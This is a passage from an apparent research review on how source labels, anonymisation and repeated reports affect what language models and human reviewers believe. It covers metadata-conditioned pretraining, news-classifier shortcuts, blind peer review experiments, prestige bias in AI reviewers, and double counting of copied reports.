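A model trained with web addresses responds to one in the prompt, even if the site doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster.com" for a test of elementary science. These addresses raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi chose an address to match each task, which raised the average score in their test from 47.8 to 48.3.

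The wrong web address can lower a model's score. On common-sense questions without solved examples, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the address must have changed how the model used what it had learned.

This use of a label differs from its use in debates and web searches. An address at the start of the prompt indicates what kind of page the model is writing, while a label on a piece of evidence identifies who made a claim. A model that answers more accurately as Fact Monster than as 4chan has evidently learned something about the two sites, but it could still accept a false claim from a 4chan post that a search system put in its prompt.

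In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated the effect of labels in training from that of labels in the prompt. They trained models on about 42 billion tokens of news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and gave each question two different country labels. The table shows how often the model's preference between the two answers shifted toward the correct one for both countries.

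| Where the labels appeared | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| Training and prompt | 7.8% | 24.1% |

Most of the ability came from the prompt and the size of the model, since a model can use a label like "Country: Japan" without special training. Labels in training added 2 to 3 points. Each model was trained only once, so some of that gain could be due to chance. Without labels in the prompt, the two versions of the question were identical, so the rate was zero for every model.

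Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how well models trained on news from one continent predicted new articles from that continent. Models trained with labels did worse when the labels were missing, but still better than models trained without labels. This conflicts with the 5-point loss that Gao and colleagues found when they kept addresses on every document. But the two studies used different measures, and a model can predict text well while answering exam questions badly.

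### Names, codes and no labels on the same data

The most useful experiment for choosing a policy would train separate models on the same documents with real source names, stable pseudonyms or no labels, then test which sources each model believes. No such experiment appears to have been published. In the closest comparison, Gao and colleagues replaced each web domain with a pseudonym in the form of a fixed random code, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0".

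| Label in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Real domain, such as "en.wikipedia.org" | 56.7 |
| Random code for each domain | 56.7 |
| Ending of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |

The codes worked as well as the real domains, so the meaning of the names added nothing to these scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help by grouping related documents. Large, vague groups such as "org" helped less. Grouping by topic worked about as well as grouping by source, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on identifying who wrote a document.

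This is encouraging for the pseudonym policy and agrees with the random-tag experiment. But the researchers dropped every kind of label before the end of training, and the benchmarks contain no conflicts between sources, so two models with the same average score could still differ in which newspaper they believe. A developer also presumably couldn't steer a model trained on the codes by inventing an address, because the model would never have learned to connect the words in an address with what a site publishes.

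### Classifiers that learned the site instead of the story

A model can still learn to recognise a source when source labels are removed from its training data. Research had shown this by 2021 with news classifiers, which are programs that read an article and assign it to a category, such as reliable or unreliable.

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to tell reliable news articles from unreliable ones by their titles and text. When the test articles came from the same sites as the training articles, the model was right 96.9% of the time. On sites it had never seen, accuracy fell to 80.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which sites the researchers held back.

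They then shuffled the reliability ratings among the sites, so that the ratings no longer reflected quality. RoBERTa still predicted the shuffled ratings of new articles 95.0% of the time. It could do this only by recognising each site from its articles and memorising that site's rating.

The training data encouraged this behaviour. Checking articles one by one is slow, so every article in the dataset carried its site's overall rating, even accurate reports from poorly rated sites. A model could therefore match the labels by recognising the site and repeating its rating. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing such models on sites that don't appear in training.

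For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each individually rated left, centre or right, and deleted the names of outlets and authors from the text. BERT, an early language model, classified 79.8% of the test articles correctly when it had trained on other articles from the same outlets, but only 36.8% of the same test articles when those outlets were missing from training. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 41.7%.

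Only about 3% of the articles had a different leaning from their outlet, so a model that recognised the outlet could easily get nearly every training article right. Deleting the names didn't prevent models from recognising outlets. In a separate test with 73 outlets, BERT identified the correct one for 80% of articles.

### Training a model to look past the source

Baly and colleagues tried two ways of making BERT ignore the outlet. In the first, a second classifier tries to identify the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article, and training changes that representation to make the classifier fail. The quantity that training reduces is

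error on political leaning − 0.7 × error on outlet

Training BERT to make the outlet harder to identify raised its accuracy on unseen outlets from 36.8% to 46.2%.

The other method trains on sets of three articles on the same topic. Two have the same leaning but come from different outlets, and the third shares an outlet with one of them but has a different leaning. Training moves the representations of the first two closer together and pushes the third away, so similarity comes to depend on the argument instead of the house style. Accuracy rose to 51.4%.

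The researchers then gave the classifier information about each outlet, taken from how its Twitter followers described themselves. Using only this information, the classifier scored 62.7% on unseen outlets. Adding the ordinary BERT model raised the score only to 63.1%, because that model had also mostly learned about outlets. Adding the model trained on sets of three instead raised it to 72.0%, because that model complemented the outlet information by judging content instead of detecting the source.

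This gives developers a reason to train a model to judge content alone before giving it information about sources. The evidence is limited to one training run per method and 12 test outlets. It may also overstate how useful source information is, because an outlet's political leaning is much more consistent than the accuracy of its individual claims.

A third approach keeps the source label in training and cancels its influence afterwards. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies it to clinical notes from two collections. The classifier sees the text x and the source s in training. To judge a new note, it averages its predictions over both sources:

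Σ P(y | x, s) · P(s)

The adjustment differs from the predictive distribution only in how it weights the prediction for each source. A model that infers the source uses p(s | x), the probability of the source given the text, as the weight. The adjustment uses P(s), the overall share of notes from that source, so a note's style can't change the weights.

Suppose two hospitals each supply half the notes, and a condition appears in 90% of the first hospital's notes and 10% of the second's. A new note has the first hospital's style but contains no medical evidence for or against the condition. A classifier that recognises the style gives the condition a probability near 90%, while the adjusted classifier gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%. The adjusted answer is safer if the hospitals' patients may change, but it ignores useful evidence if they stay the same.

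Here a label in training makes a model *less* dependent on the source. Because the classifier receives the source directly, it doesn't need to infer it from the style of the text. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a test for such methods that changes how often each source appears with each answer between training and testing. The overall shares of sources and answers stay fixed, so any drop in accuracy must come from the changed link between them. Both papers use simple classifiers, and it's unclear how well the adjustment would work for a language model that writes free text and handles text from thousands of sources.

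Reinforcement learning made Su and colleagues' larger fact-checking model depend more on trust labels. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach models not to rely on cues such as an authority's endorsement or a reported consensus.

Such a model might also dismiss authorities who are right. To check, the researchers added endorsements of the *correct* option to questions from MMLU-Pro. The trained model answered 89.3% of them correctly, compared with 84.7% for the untrained one. Given the reported gains, both must have scored about 77% without the endorsements, so endorsements still influenced the trained model's answers. The researchers conclude that it had learned to verify endorsements instead of rejecting them all.

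The percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case the models would differ by only seven questions, which could be chance. The result is good evidence that the training didn't stop the model from responding to authority, but weak evidence that it made the model better at using authority. A harder test would use a source that is right 80% or 90% of the time, so that neither ignoring it nor always following it gives the best score.

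## What blind peer review shows, and whether authors stay hidden

Academic journals and conferences were hiding sources from judges long before AI developers had to consider it. They have to decide whether the researchers who review a paper should know who wrote it. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but the authors don't learn who the reviewers are. Double-blind review hides both, and open review hides neither. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, sociology journals came up with the idea of hiding authors in the 1950s, and the *American Sociological Review* was the first to require it, by having authors put their names on a detachable cover page. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) cites a survey of 553 journals in which 58% used double-blind review, 37% single-blind and 5% open.

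Single-blind review amounts to a real-name policy and double-blind review to a no-label policy. Experiments that compare the two change what a reviewer sees while judging a paper, as a prompt experiment changes what a model sees while answering. They don't show what a reader would learn from years of reading unlabelled papers.

### Which authors gain from being named

Blank (1991) ran an experiment on 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* over two years in the late 1980s. The journal hid authors' identities from reviewers for every other paper it received. An editorial assistant removed the name and affiliation from the title page and usually checked the first page for other clues, as Snodgrass describes in *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*. Reviewers were more critical of papers when they couldn't see who wrote them, and the journal accepted fewer of those papers. *What Do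 Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) gives the acceptance rates for four groups of institutions.

| Authors' institution | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked of the top 20 | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Rest of the top 20 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Next group | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Lowest-ranked group | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Names helped authors in the middle of the ranking and made little difference at either end. Men's acceptance rate was 15% with names and 11% without, while women's didn't change significantly. The experiment included too few papers by women to show whether hiding names narrows the gap between men and women.

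Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two policies at a conference on web search and data mining. Nearly all of the 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether the authors' fame or affiliations also helped predict the other reviewers' recommendations. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top technology company by 2.10. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 raises a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. Average scores were about the same with and without names, so seeing the names changed which papers reviewers favored.

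These multipliers may be too high. Reviewers requested papers, and those who could see names requested more from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interests. The blind scores were also a rough measure of quality, since the scores two blind reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top companies were better in ways that the blind reviewers missed and the reviewers who saw names noticed, the effect of that quality would be wrongly attributed to the name.

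Disagreement between reviewers also makes a famous 1982 experiment hard to interpret. Largent and Snodgrass recount that Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers from prestigious psychology departments, gave them invented authors at obscure institutions, and sent them back to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. But no papers went back under their original names, so nobody knows how many the journals would have rejected anyway. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* found that single-blind and double-blind reviewers of 530 conference submissions agreed on only 40% of the top-rated ones, and attributes part of the disagreement to noise.

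### One paper, two possible authors

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) had hundreds of reviewers judge the same paper, to avoid differences between papers. The paper, on finance, was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They work at the same institute, and both took part in the study. The *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent reviewers a manuscript that carried Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. The paper wasn't online, so reviewers couldn't look up its authors. The main comparison uses 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before seeing any name.

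| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" recommendation by about 3.2 (a log-odds shift of about +1.2), and Inoua's roughly halved them (about −0.7). Reviewers shown Smith's name even gave higher ratings to things they could see for themselves, such as whether the figures and tables were appropriate.

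Names also affected who agreed to review. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% of the researchers who replied accepted it, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew Inoua was the author when they accepted judged the paper less harshly than those who found out later, and his disadvantage compared with an anonymous paper was no longer statistically significant. Measuring only how reviewers respond to a name can therefore overstate an unknown author's disadvantage in ordinary single-blind review.

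The experiment used a single paper and two names, which may also suggest different national backgrounds. It gives strong evidence that the name mattered, but the size of the effect could be quite different for other papers and for names that contrast less sharply.

### Reputation at a large AI conference

In November 2025, a software fault exposed the identities of authors and reviewers at several AI conferences, and some researchers responded by calling for open review. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how open review would affect authors, using ratings from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR hides authors' names but lets authors post their papers online before review, where a reviewer could find them. The study compares papers posted before review began with papers posted only after the decisions or not at all.

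The researchers rated the prestige of each author's institution on a ten-step scale and averaged the ratings across each paper's authors. Each step up was associated with a review score 0.071 points higher for papers already online and 0.050 points higher for the others, on a scale from 0 to 10. From the bottom step to the top, that is an advantage of 0.64 points for papers already online and 0.45 points for the others. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but it was smaller and not significant when the researchers used only the first author's institution (p = 0.306).

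Most of the advantage was therefore present even when reviewers had no online copy to find, perhaps because authors at prestigious institutions write better papers. Because authors who post early also tend to come from higher-ranked institutions, Zhao and colleagues treat the extra advantage as an upper limit on the effect of visible reputation. But it could understate that effect, since some reviewers probably never looked for the online version. Reputation mattered most for papers rated near the borderline for acceptance and hardly at all for very good or very bad ones.

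### AI reviewers and prestigious names

In the same paper, the researchers also had five AI models rate 600 of the submissions four times each. One prompt omitted the author. The others described the author as a less established researcher, a mid-career one, or a senior one with more than 100,000 citations. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored papers between 0.2 and 0.6 points higher when the author was described as senior rather than less established. The allowed ratings are two points apart, so a rise of 0.5 is equivalent to one review in four moving up a step.

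The effect persisted when the models read nine pages of the main text instead of just the abstract. Models should rely less on the author's reputation when they can read more of a paper, but it is unclear whether the extra text weakened the effect because the published averages for one standard setup differ, at 0.32 in one comparison and 0.18 in another.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on an older and smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. They attached 40 invented author names and four real universities, in every combination, to ten recent *PNAS* papers. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and a much less prestigious public university from each one's state. The model judged each combination 50 times in each of five tasks, such as scoring the paper as an editor or recommending rejection as a reviewer. This produced about 400,000 named responses and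 2,500 anonymous ones.

A low-prestige university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised recommended rejections from 6.7% to 7.2%, or one more for every 200 reviews. The drop in editor scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and held up after correcting for the number of tests, but the effect on rejections was fragile. In the reviewer's scores and recommended rejections, a low-prestige affiliation hurt women more than men. All ten papers had passed review at a selective journal, so few were near the point of rejection. Prestige could matter more for weaker papers.

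Showing any author reduced recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, a larger effect than changing the university, so even an author at a low-prestige university did better than an anonymous one. In Huber's experiment, the little-known author did worse than an anonymous one. GPT-4o-mini may have recommended rejecting anonymous manuscripts more often because it treated them as less finished, which would have little to do with reputation.

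Howell and colleagues also describe an audit of nine models on machine-learning papers, which found a consistent preference for highly ranked institutions. Some biases were hard to see in the models' stated ratings but appeared in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating. A developer who looks only at the stated ratings could therefore miss an effect that would change a close decision.

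### Prejudice or reasonable inference

Howell and colleagues argue that these effects are bias, and that the university adds no information about the work because the text is identical in every condition. They also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure much more often to those at prestigious universities. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive ones, so at least some of what such models associate with prestige is wrong.

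A name can still be informative when the text is identical, because a reviewer can't check from the text that an experiment took place, just as a reader can't check the arsenic reading from the village well. Largent and Snodgrass report that some defenders of single-blind review argue that an affiliation is some evidence that the authors did the work and that their laboratory could carry out a difficult technique. Randomly assigning names shows how much a judge relies on them, but researchers need to know how the real authors' papers turned out to tell whether that reliance is reasonable.

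Laband and Piette (1994), in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, made a similar objection to Blank's experiment. The experiment showed that names changed which papers the journal accepted, but it did not show what became of the rejected papers. They also suggested that a reviewer might rely on an author's name, even when this leads to worse decisions, because judging a new paper takes more effort than going by the average quality of the author's earlier ones.

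Uchida ran an experiment at a computational neuroscience conference that assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who didn't. Unlike the reviewers in Tomkins's experiment, they didn't choose their papers. They scored each submission from 1 to 10 based on its title, a short abstract and a two-page summary. Students scored 0.53 points below more senior applicants when names were visible and 0.18 points below when names were hidden. Hiding names lowered the senior applicants' scores and left the students' almost unchanged. It also reduced the gap between applicants from top-20 institutions and others from 0.79 to 0.54 points.

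Five years later, Uchida counted each paper's citations. Reviewers' scores predicted citations equally well whether or not they had seen the authors' names. If names carried useful information, scores given with names should have predicted better. Selecting papers without names would have lowered the average citation count of the selected papers by at most about five. The average paper had about 26 citations, so the experiment can't rule out a modest loss of quality. But names had a good chance of helping, because the reviewers saw only a short summary of each paper. Citations may also favour well-known authors, which would make names look more informative than they are.

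The result is surprising because institutions did predict citations. Papers from lower-ranked institutions ended up with about 13 fewer citations than papers from the top 20. Reviewers may already have seen most of that difference in the content of the submissions. Uchida also suggests that the useful information about quality in names was cancelled out by the mistaken beliefs and favouritism they encouraged.

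To look for those causes, Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference and asked reviewers to predict each paper's citations and the quality of the author's talk. Combined with a statistical model of the scores, their answers suggest that students lost points because reviewers underestimated their papers and expected worse talks from them. Neither expectation explained the gap between institutions, which is consistent with a plain preference for top-ranked institutions.

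Some evidence suggests that ICLR selected papers better after it began hiding authors' names in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) analysed 5,027 submissions and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the change. Papers that ICLR rejected before the change also received more citations than those it rejected afterwards, which suggests that double-blind reviewers were better at spotting weak papers. But other things at the conference may also have changed between those years.

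Hiding names doesn't necessarily make reviewers read more carefully, however. In a 1998 experiment that Largent and Snodgrass describe, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, took a paper it had already accepted and added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation. Reviewers found about as many of them whether or not they knew who wrote the paper. Removing the name can therefore stop it from influencing the verdict without helping the reader judge the content better.

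The AI experiments don't yet include this kind of evidence. They assigned reputations to papers regardless of who wrote them, so the reputations couldn't have helped the models even if real ones would. A better test would show a model real submissions with and without their authors' publication records, then compare how well its ratings predict later outcomes. Adding known errors to some papers would also show whether an impressive record makes the model overlook mistakes.

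### How often reviewers identify the authors

All of these comparisons rely on blind reviewers not knowing who wrote a paper. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, tested this at three software conferences in 2016 by asking reviewers to name an author if they thought they knew one. A guess counted as correct if it named at least one author.

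| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a correct guess | 9.8% | 25.6% | 19.1% |
| Share of guesses that were correct | 72.1% | 85.3% | 74.1% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 24.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| Acceptance rate with no guesses | 21.2% | 20.7% | 6.8% |
| Acceptance rate with a correct guess | 22.0% | 31.6% | 22.3% |
| Acceptance rate with only wrong guesses | 23.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

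Most reviewers didn't name an author, so hiding names worked for most reviews. It worked less well for papers, because each had at least three reviewers, and often at least one of them identified an author. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than others, but their guesses were generally no more accurate. Some reviewers may have recognised an author without saying so. Largent and Snodgrass review older studies from several fields, in which authors stayed hidden in 53% to 79% of cases. Uchida also invited blind reviewers to guess, and most of their guesses were wrong.

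At PLDI, papers with only wrong guesses were accepted about as often as papers with a correct one, and both were accepted much more often than papers with no guesses. Le Goues and colleagues suggest that reviewers were more willing to guess when they liked a paper, because they associated good work with researchers they knew. A reviewer's opinion of a paper can therefore affect who they think wrote it, as well as the other way round. If the reviewer then treats that belief as further evidence of quality, they count the same impression twice.

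Few of the guesses appear to have depended on writing style. At ASE, reviewers most often gave the paper's topic as their reason, followed by references to earlier work, data or code. Some had already read a draft. Software can use similar clues. Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which programs identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier papers.

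### What a model recognises without a label

Language models can also recognise a paper from their training data. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from their ten papers, but GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. It had no internet access, and the published versions appeared after its training ended. The researchers attribute the recognition to preprints and media coverage in the training data. After they changed the titles and abstracts, the model could no longer name the authors.

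They argue that hiding names is easier to enforce with a model than with people, because a model sees only the text it receives. This keeps it from learning who wrote a paper through gossip or conference talks, but it might still recognize the work from its training. That risk is greatest for well-known work, where reputation is also likely to matter most. A model's failure to name an author doesn't rule out recognition, since it might still respond to a familiar passage without being able to say where it came from.

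A model can identify a text's source from its style even if it has never seen the text, as the earlier tests with news outlets and *Guardian* writers showed. But those tests used a classifier trained to identify sources, so they show that style carries this information without showing that it affects which claims a model accepts as true.

A model's writing can also reveal its source without a label. In a debate between different models, an agent might recognise its own phrasing even after a developer has removed the words "self" and "peer". Dietrich's mixed panels showed no significant change when model names were hidden, which could mean that the names didn't matter or that the agents recognised one another anyway. Asking each agent to pick its own answer out of an anonymous list would help distinguish these explanations.

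If a text's style hints at its source, a model could still trust some sources more than others after their names are removed. Suppose two sites are equally common, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 30%. A model that sees the names can treat their claims as 60 points apart in reliability. Now suppose the names are removed, but the model can identify the site from style 80% of the time. A claim that reads like the better site's has an expected reliability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, and one that reads like the worse site's has 42%. Because some of each site's claims read like the other's, the average difference in trust between the sites falls from 60 points to about 22.

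The remaining difference still helps accuracy, but it depends on how a text sounds. One in five of the better site's claims reads like the worse site's and gets only 42%. An unknown writer with reliable information but an unfashionable style would have the same problem, with no name to correct the impression.

The experiment with artificial languages suggests that removing labels from the training data could even make a model better at this kind of inference. The news classifier trained on shuffled ratings also attached a rating to each site it recognised, but its training rewarded it for predicting those ratings.

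Ordinary pretraining has no such ratings, so a language model would have to learn which styles are reliable from how well claims written in them agree with the rest of its data. Krasheninnikov's experiment showed that this can happen with explicit tags. Nobody appears to have repeated it with two writing styles in place of the tags, one for true definitions and one for false ones. If styles had the same effect, swapping source labels in the prompt wouldn't reveal it, because the model would be relying on the style. To detect it, a developer would have to give the model the same claim in each source's style and compare how strongly it believed each version.

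## Forged names and repeated anonymous claims

Removing names takes away the reader's easiest way to tell whether two reports come from the same source, though the source may still be recognisable by its style. Someone who posts an anonymous claim many times can make it look as though many witnesses agree. The same false impression can arise without dishonesty, since newspapers reprint the same agency stories every day. Names can also mislead, because anyone who writes a document can put a false name on it.

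### One report or three

In the worked example, where half the sources are good and half are poor, one unlabelled report has a likelihood ratio of 4.06, which raises the probability of the answer it names from 25% to 57.5%. Three independent reports of the same answer multiply the odds by 4.06³, or about 67, raising the probability to about 96%. Three copies of one report should leave the probability at 57.5%, because copies match the original whether it is right or wrong.

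A reader without identifiers sees three matching reports in both cases. Suppose it starts by thinking copying and independence are equally likely. Copies always match, while three independent reports would all name the same option only about 20% of the time, so the match makes copying more likely. The reader should put the probability of copying at about 83% and the probability that the answer is correct at 64%. Even a reader that started with only a 10% suspicion of copying should give the answer only an 82% probability, well below 96%.

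Many reports are only partly independent of each other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) compares buying the same newspaper twice with buying two newspapers that based their stories on one wire report. The second newspaper adds some evidence, but less than if it had done its own reporting.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after the practice of one party posing as many, gives a formula for such cases. If the errors in m reports follow a normal distribution and every pair has correlation ρ, the reports are worth as much as

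m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 32 reports are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 2. The paper also tested what happens when a program ignores this and treats every report from an AI agent as independent. As the number of reports from the same origin rose from 1 to 32, the share of the program's stated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%.

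### Preferences between types of source

Schuster and colleagues used their conflicting tables to test how 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, weigh repetition against a source's standing. The sources were government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers, people with common names, and social media accounts. Like the people and places in the tables, they were fictional, so the models could not have learned about any of them in training. The researchers showed the models all 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders. They measured source preference as the change in an answer's probability when they included the sources.

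All the models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source available. Overall, they preferred government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, which ranked almost equally. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above the other two. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. But when the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, their answers significantly contradicted their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

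These preferences might be sensible on average, but the experiment can't show that, because neither table was true. The results on repetition are clearer. The researchers set a government agency against social media, then strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
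| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to favouring social media. In the third, the models kept their preference for the government. Repeating the same source's claim shifted the models about five times as much as adding a second source, although a second source should count for more. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, which is a direct reason to be wary of the no-label policy.

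Not every model responds to repetition this way. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) collected 336,000 ratings of statements in simulated news feeds. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as more true, while Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every quality, including how interesting they were. Repetition did not raise GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and made it mildly sceptical.

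### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preferences. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, using an unchanged copy of the model as its teacher. The teacher saw each conflict without repetition. The student saw it both with and without a repeated table, and training moved its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. Writing D for the distance between two sets of probabilities, the quantity that training reduced was

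0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

The second term teaches the model to ignore the extra copy, and the first keeps it from losing its preferences between sources. A short final stage used only the first term.

Training used newspapers and individuals as sources, while the tests used government agencies and social media accounts, with new fictional people and places. When a government source competed with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 (79.2%), and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a government source competed with social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government source grew from 3.4 points to 9.1.

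These results combine the fine-tuning with an instruction to consider credibility, so they don't show the effect of the training alone. They also come from one small model that answered with a single letter, without written reasoning. A more basic problem is that the training never rewarded the model for counting independent confirmations. After training, it treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts sharing one table. That is right if one account copied the other, but a model that ignores all agreement would also ignore agreement among three witnesses who had each seen the event.

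### Noticing independence and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models distinguish these situations when the prompt states where each message came from. In their scenarios, messengers pass on records, such as a photograph or a log entry, without adding anything. One messenger reports a record. Then either the same messenger repeats it, or a second messenger reports the same record or an independent one. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the models' support for the reported answer in the 300 main scenarios.

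| Model | Same messenger repeats the record | Second messenger, same record | Second record in place of the shared one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |

All five models gave the most weight to independent evidence. Opus 4.7 was also swayed by plain repetition, while GPT-6 Sol became less likely to accept a claim that the same messenger repeated. When asked, all five models matched messages to their records at least 97% of the time, so failure to notice the origin can't explain these differences. Individual models also don't use independence consistently across scenarios. In another set of scenarios, which also varied the sources' past accuracy, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 70.2.

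The unresolved scenarios have no correct answer, so a larger shift is not necessarily a better one. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses yes/no questions for which the correct weight can be calculated exactly. Two sources each issue three reports, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt explains how the reports arise and how strongly those from one source depend on each other. The table shows how many independent reports three matching reports from the same source are worth, and how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

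| Correlation between a source's reports | Correct weight | Weight given by Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Haiku counted three copies as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct weights, so some current models can avoid double counting, at least when the prompt describes precisely how the reports depend on each other.

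A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. This brought Haiku's probabilities closer to the correct ones when the reports were copies, but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly on the independent reports and so discarded good evidence, which took their probabilities from nearly exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. The instruction is therefore safe only if the developer knows that the reports are copies, or close to it.

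### Copies in the news

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for copying and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models false claims about invented people, reported by invented outlets. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
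|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no way to check either. A note saying that the reports shared an origin did not significantly change the two small models' answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Three copies of one story provide only as much evidence as one report, and the model accepted single reports 64% of the time. With the note, it rejected every claim, true or false. A mistaken note could therefore make such a model reject accurate news.

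The alternative is to remove the copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues built a program that groups apparent copies of a report and passes on only the earliest from each group. To test it, they inserted claims into real articles. A judge model classified each claim as accepted or rejected, and a second model was trained on the accepted ones.

With phi4 as the judge, acceptance of false claims fell from 57% to 9% when the reports were reprints and from 67% to 14% when phi4 had reworded them. Acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. The result for reprints overstates the benefit, because the researchers had identified those reprints with part of the same program. But the improvement carried over to training, where the second model learned 16% of the reprinted falsehoods about invented people, down from 82%.

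In a simulated version of this test, repetition hardly mattered once a claim had been accepted. The second model absorbed 86% of the falsehoods about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on one copy of each claim. However, its training also revisited accepted claims, so even a claim that arrived once appeared several times. Ordinary pretraining has no such review, and in the earlier storage experiments, models retained more when each fact appeared more often.

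The program could not detect sources that had agreed on a false story without copying each other. It also caught only 17% of pairs in which two news outlets had independently rewritten the same wire story or press release, because journalists usually add new names and figures.

### What a verified name can fix

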